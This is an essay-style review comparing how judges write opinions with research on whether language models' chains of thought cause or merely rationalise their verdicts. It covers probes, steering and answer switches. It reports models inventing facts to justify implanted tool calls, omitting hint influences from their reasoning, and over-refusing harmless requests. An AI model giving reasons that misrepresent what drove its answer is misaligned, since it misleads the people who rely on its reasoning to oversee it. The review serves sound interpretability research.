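How often a model opens with a verdict depends on the task and even on how the responses are labelled, details that few people would think to report. Qwen3-8B always opened with a verdict on a test of short instruction-following tasks. On JudgeBench, it did so on 51% of pairs when the responses were labelled X and Y, and on 68% when the labels were 1 and 2. Researchers should therefore check how often a model opens with a verdict unprompted before they count switches.

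### Switch rates and the type of training

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers eight models gave before and after writing a chain of thought. The multiple-choice tests covered common sense, reading comprehension, law school entrance questions and graduate-level science. Earlier research had found that reasoning helped little on most of these tests.

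The models had three kinds of training. Instruction-tuned models learn from example replies and human feedback. Reasoning models are trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Distilled models learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. The gains in the table are simple averages of the results for each model and test.

| Type of model | Answers that changed | Average gain in accuracy |
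|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 0.5 points |
| Reasoning | 24% | 13.6 points |
| Distilled | 65% | 29.8 points |

The high rate for distilled models partly reflects a version of the first-token problem. On a common-sense test with five options, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 19% of answers right before reasoning and 86% afterwards. Random guessing would get 20%, and a model that started with a random guess would change its answer about 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size from a related family, got 87% without any reasoning. The distilled model's first answer was therefore probably an artifact of forcing it to answer before reasoning.

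Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how evenly each model's initial probabilities were spread over the options, on a scale where 1 means all options were equally likely. On the same common-sense test, the distilled models averaged 0.59 and the instruction-tuned models 0.14. In many cases the distilled models had no answer until they had written their reasons, so it would be misleading to say that they reconsidered their answers 65% of the time.

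Instruction-tuned and reasoning models changed their answers about equally often, but with very different results. For the instruction-tuned models, changes from right to wrong nearly cancelled out changes from wrong to right. The switch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether writing improves verdicts.

### How much text follows the last switch

Datta and colleagues tracked answers sentence by sentence, mostly in models from the Qwen3 family. Averaged over four kinds of task, the smallest of these, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer in 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last switch. These are its smoothed results for each task:

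| Task | Queries in which the answer changed | Tokens after the last switch (share of reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 867 (43%) |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 77% | 1,193 (52%) |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 (45%) |
| Choosing a software tool | 1% | 856 (57%) |

The 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Without the tool task, in which the right choice was presumably obvious, the figure would be about 43%. The token counts also appear to cover only the queries in which the answer changed. In the others, the model had its final answer before it wrote anything.

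*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) also found a similar amount of text after the answer settles, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens across five models. But this measure starts from the first point at which the model's answer matches its final one. If a model reaches D, switches to B and later returns to D, everything after the first D counts as redundant, including the text that led to both changes.

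The switch is often abrupt. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which covers three models from different developers, a single sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. This would fit the invented trace, where the sentence about the wrong date decided the answer. It also fits the judges' accounts of finding a case or a gap that made a result impossible to defend.

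In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, a model stopped early could rarely give the right answer, and its accuracy rose gradually as it completed more steps. The type of problem may explain the difference. A model can favour one of four options from the start, but it usually can't give the result of a long calculation before doing the intermediate steps. Datta and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. When they removed almost all of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 points on maths problems.

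### Decisions to comply or refuse

A model that receives a possibly dangerous request can err by complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether reasoning reduces both errors. They gave four models 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, and generated 32 replies to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off. Four classifiers labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and the majority of the 32 replies determined the label for that request.

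Between 70% and 97% of requests received the same label with and without reasoning, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. When they reasoned, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. A court would resemble the first three models if writing opinions made it excuse more late appeals both from claimants the agency had misled and from claimants who had forgotten the deadline.

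The majority label can hide large changes. If a model refused a request in 16 of 32 replies without reasoning and in none with it, the label would be "comply" both times. Ri and colleagues therefore also counted any movement in the right direction and measured the average change in refusal rates. The results were much the same, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

They then cut the reasoning short and generated several replies from each partial text. After the first 20% of the reasoning, replies from the same text nearly always agreed on whether to comply, with average disagreement below what a 94–6 split would produce. The models may still have decided while writing that first fifth, which can contain a good deal of analysis when the chain of thought is long.

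The text often seemed to change direction when the verdict was already largely settled. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In 15% to 34% of the chains of thought, the text changed direction at least once. For each change, they generated 100 replies from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the replies, and about three quarters of the changes came at points where at least 95% of the replies already went the same way.

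Some of those sentences could only have had a small effect. If 98% of replies are already refusals, another argument for refusing can raise the figure by only two percentage points. An argument for complying could have lowered it much more, but usually didn't lower it. When a change in the text had a significant effect, the replies moved in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time. The models could change their verdicts while writing, but did so much less often than the apparent hesitation in their reasoning would suggest.

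### Difficulty and the direction of switches

Models often change their answers more on harder questions. In smoothed results from Datta and colleagues, answers changed in 51% of queries on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and in 56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rate for Qwen3-4B on ordinary multiple-choice questions was 33%. But on problems from a 2026 maths competition, the rate was 73%, slightly lower than on the easier maths problems. The type of answer seems to matter as well as the difficulty, because a first guess at a number is unlikely to be right.

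But models often keep their first answer even on hard questions. Only 5% of the final answers on Humanity's Last Exam were right, yet in almost half of the queries the answer stayed the same from start to finish. Most of these were presumably wrong answers that the reasoning did not correct, like the 15 wrong results in the earlier example for which the judges wrote opinions without difficulty. Model size had no consistent effect on how often answers changed.

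Reasoning sometimes helps a great deal. In an experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the analytical section of the law school test from 32% to 89%, so at least 57% of the model's answers must have changed from wrong to right. These questions require working out which arrangements satisfy a set of rules, so a model can check each option in writing. On common-sense questions, where there was less to work out, the same model's accuracy went from 85% to 84%.

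Models seem to correct themselves much less often once they have written an answer down. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight models wrote on maths problems after first stating a possible answer. More than 90% of the later passages of reflection ended with the same answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. This extra text made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

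That finding supports Oldfather's conjecture that writers become committed to a draft, but does not prove it, because a first answer that follows several pages of calculation may be hard to improve. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), models that began with a wrong step usually finished with a wrong answer. This gives the conjecture some further support, though difficult problems could explain both errors.

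A change of approach can even be a bad sign. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million chains of thought from small models working on maths, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. About 6.3% contained a clear shift in strategy, and those chains tended to be less accurate than the others. Models may shift more often when they are struggling, but the shifts were not reliably helpful even when uncertainty was high. Telling an uncertain model to reconsider worked better, and raised accuracy on one set of maths problems by 8.4 percentage points.

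Reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured a model's preferences at five points in its reasoning on questions about images that it had answered wrongly. On average, the right option was slightly ahead before the model wrote anything, but a wrong option had overtaken it by the end of the first quarter of the reasoning and stayed ahead. This is the kind of harm that Oldfather feared from putting a judgment into words, though the study does not show how often it happens because it looked only at errors.

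### What an unchanged answer can hide

If a model gives the same answer before and after its reasoning, the reasoning may still have affected it. A model might start with a 55% probability of choosing B and finish with a 95% probability. B is the most likely answer both times, so the verdict doesn't change, but the model has become much less likely to choose anything else. The reasoning might also have checked B against a serious objection and confirmed B, as a useful check should when the verdict is correct.

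Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the probability of a model's final answer after each step of its reasoning. For instruction-tuned models, the probability barely changed on most tests, though it changed more on the graduate-level science questions. For distilled models, it rose clearly, often sharply at the last step. Among the reasoning models, it was often flat for Qwen3-32B but changed noticeably for QwQ-32B, even when QwQ-32B's answer stayed the same.

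A flat average is weaker evidence that the reasoning didn't affect the verdict than a flat line from a single run. To draw their graphs, the researchers stretched each chain of thought to a common length and averaged the probabilities at each point. If the probability dipped briefly a third of the way through one run and near the end of another, both dips would almost disappear from the average.

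Writing out reasons can make a model more confident in its verdict even when those reasons leave out something that caused the verdict. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, two of the smaller distilled models often became more confident in the hinted answer as they wrote, although their reasoning never mentioned the hint.

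The reasoning models showed nearly the reverse. Their confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and stayed fairly steady, even when they acknowledged the hint. In those cases, they accurately described an influence that had taken effect before they began to write.

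## Verdicts that can be read from a model before it reasons

Interrupting a model to ask for its verdict can produce an answer it would not otherwise have had. With an open model, whose parameters are public, researchers can instead examine the numbers it computes while it reads the case. If researchers can read the verdict from those numbers before the model has written anything, the reasons it then writes may be a rationalisation.

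### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that makes predictions from these numbers. Researchers run the model on hundreds of cases, record its activations just before it starts to reason, and train the probe to predict the verdict the model eventually gives. They then test the probe on new cases. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random case with one verdict above a random case with the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

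A probe's high score shows that the activations contain information that predicts the verdict, but the model may not have reached one yet. If an appeal arrives a year late, a clerk who checks the date can predict the result before the judge opens the file. The probe may likewise have detected a feature of the question that usually leads to one answer.

Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the verdict. Researchers average the activations that precede verdict A, subtract the average for verdict B, and call the difference *v*. While the model is running, they add a multiple of *v* to its activations *h*:

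*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B. Then *v* is (2, −1). Adding *v* to a typical B case turns (1, 2) into (3, 1), which is a typical A case. If the model now gives verdict A, and adding a random vector of the same size doesn't have this effect, then this direction in the activations can influence the verdict.

Steering a model may change its verdict in several ways, for example by changing the reasons it writes or by making one final word more likely than another. The direction that best predicts the verdict may not be the best one to steer with, as *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out about probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct.

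Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that researchers can decode some information from a model, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. Probes can support the first claim and steering the second, but neither is enough to support the third, which is about operative causes. Similarly, showing that a bribe could change a judge's verdict would not show that a bribe caused a verdict she had already given.

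### Decisions to use a tool

Many models can call software tools, for example to look up the weather, and have to decide whether a request needs one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this decision in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and request set, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

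About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the scores dropped, but they were close to 1 again by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have changed its decision while writing, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

Features of the requests probably explain some of the early success. In When2Call, some requests come with no tools, so a probe could predict those decisions by detecting that the tool list is empty.

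Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool, using 100 new requests for each direction. They put the share of decisions that changed at 7% to 79%, depending on the model and test. These are the results at the strongest setting:

| Model and test | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
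| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The researchers calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they also applied it while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that a decision made before the reasoning determined the outcome. It may suggest that the text mattered, since steering changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned. If the reasoning had no effect on the decisions, turning it on should have made little difference to how many of them steering changed. A longer text gives the steering more tokens to act on, and each altered sentence can influence the next.

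Unless Esakkiraja and colleagues rescaled *v* first, their pushes also took the activations far outside their normal range. By the formula above, a strength of 1 turns a typical case of one kind into a typical case of the other, and they used strengths of 4 to 12, or 10 to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. But pushes of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so general damage alone does not explain the results.

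### Reasons for an implanted choice

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model replies that it can't play music. With steering, it writes about the same problem, adds that the user may want the volume tool after all, and sets the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two model judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the steered and unsteered replies and label what had changed. The judges gave the same label to 161 replies in which steering had made the model switch from not calling a tool to calling one. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds.

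Of the 88 such replies in which steering had made the model stop calling a tool, however, only four invented support, while 61 hedged at length or wavered between the options. For instance, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more details.

The difference may have more to do with the task than with a general habit of rationalising. A model that calls an unsuitable tool often has to invent something to put in the request, whereas a model that declines can ask a question. The researchers also told the model judges which reply they had steered, which could have made the judges readier to see weak justifications. Still, the examples show that a chain of thought can make an implanted choice look like the result of ordinary reasoning, just as a judge's opinion can do for a biased decision.

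Steering often failed, too. In the 55 cases where Qwen3-4B still called a tool on When2Call despite the steering, its average reasoning length grew from 208 to 477 tokens. The extra text might have helped the model keep its original decision, or it might have been a side effect of the steering that didn't affect the decision.

### Answers formed early but open to reasons

Removing or replacing a model's reasons tests more directly whether they matter. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined this test with probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which they present as evidence that models often determine an answer before reasoning. They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially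 acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

For each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly after reasoning. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In another they had GPT-5 edit the reasoning slightly so that it pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models:

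| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed when reasoning was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions involved sport. Answers about anachronisms were almost perfectly predictable in advance and rarely depended on having any reasoning, but wrong reasoning changed more than half of them for every model.

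Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasons can overturn it. Similarly, a Supreme Court justice's conference vote usually predicts their published vote but can still change, as Blackmun's did in *Garcia*. Writing the reasons can therefore matter even when early predictions of the verdict are usually accurate.

How early a model forms an answer also seems to be a poor guide to how easily wrong reasoning can change it. Probes predicted answers equally well on anachronisms and social acceptability, yet wrong reasoning changed far more answers on anachronisms. One possible explanation is that a single false claim, such as that soldiers had iPhones in 1945, can settle a question about anachronisms, while a bad argument that an action is rude is easier to set aside.

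A model that responds to reasons can also be swayed by bad ones. All of these answers were initially right, so any change made them worse. The tests leave out cases where the model's own reasoning had produced an error, and there may have been many. Reasoning lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on anachronisms from 78% to 67%.

The removal test probably understates how much models rely on reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B answered 72% of the logic questions correctly when told to give only the answer and 83% when told to reason. At least 13% of its correct answers should therefore have depended on reasoning (11 / 83), but removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers. Cox and colleagues note that the removal test's prompt still included worked examples with reasoning, which may have helped the model answer without its own reasoning.

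They also steered the models along the direction the probe had found. In every combination, this changed more answers than random pushes of the same size. The changed answers came with several kinds of reasons. One model called Lionel Messi a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him shooting a free throw was plausible. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

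The second kind of error might mean that the answer changed without help from the reasons. It might also mean only that the steering made the word "no" more likely at the end, since it continued while the model was writing its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer. One could go further and steer only before the first word of reasoning. If the model then returned to its original answer as it reasoned, the reasoning would have corrected an implanted verdict.

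Much of the steered reasoning was also incoherent. In a random sample of 200 steered wrong answers, a model judge found 108 with false premises and a conclusion that did not fit them. Only 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, as in the Messi example, and 40 had true premises that did not support it. The sample included strong steering, which produced more incoherence, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models rationalise without steering.

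### Copying the last answer

A simpler objection to experiments with altered reasoning is that, if the text ends by stating an answer, the model may copy that answer and ignore the argument before it. Similarly, a secretary who has to report the result of an appeal may read only the last line of the opinion. If that line says "affirmed" by mistake, she will report the wrong result, but we can't learn from her error how the judges decided the case.

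*The Last Word Often Wins* tests this with school maths problems and worked solutions that end with "The answer is" and a number. Introducing errors into the last third of each solution cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 97% to 21%. When the solutions did not contain the final statement, the same kind of errors reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, which suggests that the larger drop was mostly due to the final statement rather than the last steps of the working.

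Another experiment varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately. The percentages show how often each model answered correctly:

| Text given to the model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, right final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong reasoning, right final answer | 95% | 99% |
| Right reasoning, wrong final answer | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong reasoning, wrong final answer | 2% | 5% |

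The stated answer mattered much more than the argument, though correct reasoning gave some protection against a wrong conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the reasoning, but in only 2% when it came in a note before the question.

This can mislead researchers in two ways. If they damage the argument but leave the correct answer at the end, the model will probably still answer correctly, and they may conclude that its answer never depended on the reasons. If they replace the whole text, including the answer, the model will probably change its answer, and they may conclude that the new reasons caused the change.

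The objection applies only partly to Cox and colleagues. Their removal test left no answer to copy, and they told GPT-5 not to state an answer in the wrong reasoning. But a sentence like "iPhones existed in 1945" comes close to stating one. A better test of whether a model weighs reasons would give it a weak argument and a strong one for the same wrong answer, and check whether the strong one changed more verdicts.

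A model can need its reasoning to reach an answer and still ignore that reasoning when it rereads a text that already contains a conclusion. In the same maths experiments, the models worked out most answers as they wrote. But when Qwen2.5-3B reread its own solutions with a wrong final answer substituted, it followed the wrong answer 69% of the time.

### Similar reasons for opposite answers

If a model's reasons determined its answer, one might expect the reasons to be quite different when the answer changes. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* by showing models a document that contradicted a fact they might have learned in training. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

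In 71 pairs of replies, the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, measured by software that compares the meaning of texts. When the model gave the same answer twice, the average was 0.817. Unrelated replies from the same model averaged 0.140.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, and the document called him a politician. In both replies, the model described him as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one, it considered that a politician might have the same name and followed the document. In the other, it rejected the document because the claim conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

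This similarity is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it first appears. Two judges who disagree about an appeal will usually describe the same facts and many of the same precedents, and their opinions may differ only in a few decisive paragraphs. Kennedy's two drafts in *Lee v. Weisman* probably had much in common too. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. This kept superficial wording differences from affecting the score, but it may also have removed part of the reason for the decision, because the models were deciding which source to trust.

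GPT-4o was the only model with a statistically reliable difference. Its reasoning was 0.132 less similar when its answer changed. It tended to give specific details about the person when it followed the document, and otherwise to state that it had no specific knowledge. The other models contributed at most 13 pairs each, so real differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some models produced a private chain of thought as well as the reasoning in their replies. For opposite answers, the private texts were less similar than the public ones (0.709 against 0.787), mostly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reading only that model's public reasons would make the two decisions look more alike than they were.

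### Where a model judge's verdict forms

The experiments described so far concern tool use and factual questions. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 41 model judges as they compared two answers. They copied activations from a run on a changed version of the comparison into the original run, one layer at a time, and looked for the earliest layer at which this reliably reversed the verdict.

The median point was 58% of the way through the stack of layers. The researchers could not read the verdict directly from the activations until 91% of the way through. In a model with 40 layers, those points would be at about layer 23 and layer 36. The middle layers seem to contain what decides the verdict in a form that later layers can use but that cannot yet be read directly. When model judges scored a single answer against a set of criteria, the verdict formed later, in the last tenth of the stack.

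A model runs through all its layers to produce a single token, so "58%" refers to a depth in those layers, not a point in the model's written reasons. Mukherjee and Sitaram took the verdicts from the model's probabilities for the verdict tokens. Their result describes how a verdict forms within one step of computation, and does not show whether writing a paragraph of reasons first would have changed it.

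The researchers also trained probes to predict which answer people preferred, rather than which one the model judge would choose. On a test designed to make the worse answer look better, the verdicts of 50 model judges agreed with people 46% of the time, while probes that used the same models' activations agreed 85% of the time. Much of this advantage came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80%. But the probes still reached 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features.

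So some model judges gave a bad verdict even though their activations contained information that supported a better one. Similarly, a human judge may remember a relevant case but not see that it matters until she tries to write the opinion. These results don't show whether written reasons would help a model judge use this information. On two tests where models scored one answer at a time, the probes had no consistent advantage over the models' own scores.

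The same work located part of a bias that a model's explanation would be unlikely to mention, which is the preference for an answer because of its position. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, reduced this bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. This is better evidence of what causes the verdicts than the explanation is, because the verdicts became less biased when the researchers disabled the suspected cause.

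### From small open models to the frontier

Probes and steering require access to a model's activations, which companies generally do not give outsiders for their most capable models. Nearly all of the evidence above therefore comes from models much smaller than the frontier models of 2026. Mukherjee and Sitaram's collection includes models of up to 405 billion parameters, but they could alter only those that fit in the memory they had.

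Copying the last answer may largely be a problem of small models. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong final answer every time in the strictest version of the test. In a milder version, Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time. The researcher tested no frontier models, but they should rarely make this mistake if the trend continues.

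In the models that Cox and colleagues tested, there was no such decline with size in how well a probe could predict answers before the model reasoned. On the sport questions, the probe score rose from 0.81 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.96 for the largest. A more capable model can answer more questions without working them out, which may make those answers easier to predict. It may still need to reason through harder questions.

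Training may matter more than size. When Cox and colleagues tried the same methods on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes. They suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought. If so, frontier models, which also reason at length, would be less likely to reach their verdicts before reasoning.

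The two reasoning models in the tool experiment don't fit that account, since steering often changed their decisions. Choosing a tool may take less reasoning than the other tasks. Esakkiraja and colleagues also ran probes on GPT-OSS 20B and could accurately predict its tool decisions before it reasoned, though the early predictions matched the late ones less often than in the smaller models. They did not steer it because it sends each token through only some of its components, which requires a different technique. The method may therefore be part of the reason steering failed on this model in other tasks.

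The comparison of reasons for opposite answers examined only the text of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jack Lindsey and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025 by tracing the internal computations of a Claude model. They found that it planned rhyming words before writing the line of poetry that led to them, and that in one case it derived its answer from the prompt instead of from the chain of thought it had written. So early answers can occur in a leading company's models, but one case is not enough to tell how often they do, and the model is older than the frontier models of 2026.

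## Whether reasons that did not cause a verdict can still constrain it

Reasons that did not cause a verdict may still constrain it. A model may settle on a verdict before it writes a word, or defend a choice that researchers implanted by steering, and the legal realists suspected that judges also decide first and find reasons afterwards. Suppose they were right about the judge in the earlier example, who favoured a tenant out of pity and found a supporting statute only while drafting. The statute did not produce her verdict, but without it she might have had to rule for the landlord.

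The argument for screening is that a hunch may come from anywhere, including pity, prejudice or hunger, but becomes a verdict only if the judge can justify it. She doesn't have to be honest about her motives, or even know them. Golding thought of an opinion as a test in this sense. Screening improves verdicts only if some attempts at justification fail, and if it stops enough wrong verdicts to make up for any right ones it also stops.

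### The arithmetic of overturned verdicts

Take 100 cases with two possible outcomes, and a judge whose first impression is right in 70 of them. Suppose drafting leads her to overturn 40% of her wrong impressions and 5% of her right ones. On average she corrects 12 errors and introduces 3.5 new ones, so she finishes with

70 + 12 − 3.5 = 78.5

right verdicts. If drafting instead overturns 20% of each kind, she corrects 6 errors and introduces 14, and finishes with 62. She changes her mind more often in this version (20 times, compared with 15.5) and does worse.

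Call the share of first impressions that are right *p*, the rate at which drafting overturns wrong ones *a*, and the rate at which it overturns right ones *b*. Drafting produces a gain when

(1 − *p*) × *a* > *p* × *b*,

that is, when the share wrong times its rate of overturning exceeds the share right times its rate. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *b* gives *a*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*), so the test has to be more discriminating when the judge is more often right to begin with:

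| First impressions that are right | How much more often drafting must overturn wrong verdicts than right ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 time as often |
| 70% | More than 2.3 times as often |
| 90% | More than 9 times as often |
| 95% | More than 19 times as often |

This is probably less of a problem for good judges than it looks, because many of their right verdicts are in easy cases. They will have little trouble writing those opinions, so *b* should be close to zero there.

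The formula also assumes that a judge who abandons a wrong verdict moves to the right one. That must be true if only two parties can win, but a model judge that abandons a wrong score of 3 out of 10 may choose another wrong score. If only half of the abandoned wrong verdicts are replaced by right ones, the 78.5 in the example falls to 72.5.

Nobody knows *a* and *b* for a real court, because observers usually can't agree on which verdicts were right. Researchers can measure *a* and *b* for models on questions with known answers. The instruction-tuned models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested were close to the break-even point, changing about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

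The causes of the first impressions don't appear in the formula, except through their effect on *p*. After drafting, the share of right verdicts is

*a* + *p* × (1 − *a* − *b*).

Suppose a bias lowers *p* from 70% to 60%. With the 40% and 5% rates, the final share falls from 78.5% to 73%. Drafting has reduced the loss from 10 percentage points to 5.5, although nobody detected the bias and no opinion mentioned it. This is the strongest argument that reasons can constrain a verdict they did not cause. It assumes that drafting exposes errors caused by bias as often as other errors, which may be too generous.

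### Verdicts that nobody tries to write

A judge who expects to write an opinion may give up a hopeless verdict before she votes. Suppose her first impression is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, and knowing she must write leads her to correct 10 of them before voting. She then votes correctly in 80 cases. Drafting corrects 8 of the remaining 20 errors and spoils 4 of the 80 right verdicts, which leaves 84 right. Someone who compared her votes with her published decisions would find 12 switches and a net gain of 4. The duty to write produced a gain of 14, but the comparison misses the 10 verdicts she corrected before voting.

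Expecting to give reasons can also do harm. A trial judge may be sure that a witness is lying but unable to say how she can tell. If she expects to have to explain her decision, she may accept his story because her doubts would look weak in writing, and there would be no abandoned draft to show that this had happened.

The best evidence from real decisions is Stiglitz's study of US federal purchasing. Officials who had to justify awarding a contract without competition held more competitions, and when they held one, they never had to write the justification. In an experiment by Eberhard Feess and Roee Sarel (2018), which Engel describes, the prospect of an appeal made decisions more accurate. Engel's explanation is that people don't want to make mistakes or have others see their decisions reversed. Unlike a duty to write reasons, though, an appeal adds a reader who can overturn the verdict.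 When Liu told judges only that law students would discuss their decisions, he found no effect.

Katz reports that judges who write justifications tend to decide more formalistically, keeping to legal norms and relying less on their sense of what would be equitable. We would expect this from screening if the rule is easier to defend in writing than an exception. The result doesn't separate anticipation from drafting, because people who have to write may change their minds before they start or while writing. Researchers could separate the two by telling one group they will have to give reasons and another they won't, then recording everyone's verdict before anyone writes. Any difference at that point would be due to anticipation.

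### Reasons that bind their author later

A reason can also constrain a judge in cases she has not yet seen, as the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If a judge rules for a tenant because an email counts as written notice, her reason covers other leases and emails. Giving it commits her to deciding those cases the same way unless she can find a relevant difference. Oldfather cites the same article for the link between opinions that "won't write" and the ideal that judges should decide rationally.

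The commitment comes from what the judge wrote, so it holds whether or not that reason caused her verdict. Suppose she ruled for the first tenant out of pity. A month later, a landlord gives notice by email, and the tenant says it doesn't count. She pities this tenant just as much, but her published reason favours the landlord. If she follows that reason, it will have caused the second verdict even though it did not cause the first.

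If a judge foresees cases like this, the commitment her reasons create may also affect the first verdict. She may decide that helping one tenant is not worth creating a rule that will hurt a dozen others, or look for a narrower reason. A court that issues an order without reasons does not face that choice. Kavanaugh's worry about lock-in concerns the same commitment, which is useful for restraining a judge but dangerous when she has had too little time to think.

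The commitment is loose. The judge can say that the landlord used an address the tenant rarely checked, and it will be hard to tell whether she thinks this matters or is only using it to avoid the commitment. Engel cites an experiment by Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2021) in which judges paid only lip service to precedent, although their legal system required them to follow it. Schauer himself later asked whether precedent had ever really mattered in the US Supreme Court, a question Edmundson discusses in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court* (2007). A judge may feel more bound by her own words than by a predecessor's, but this is a guess.

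Being committed to a reason doesn't make it correct, either. If the judge relied on a repealed statute, following her earlier opinion would spread the mistake to every similar lease. It would at least treat her next tenant and her next landlord alike, and give people more chances to notice the error.

### When the law supports either side

The most serious objection to screening is that a capable writer can justify almost anything. If the law or a marking scheme supports either side, hardly any draft fails. Both *a* and *b* fall to about zero, and a judge who starts with 70 right verdicts finishes with 70, while the 30 wrong ones now come with good arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* points out that many legal questions have no objective standard that fully determines the answer, so either result may be logically defensible.

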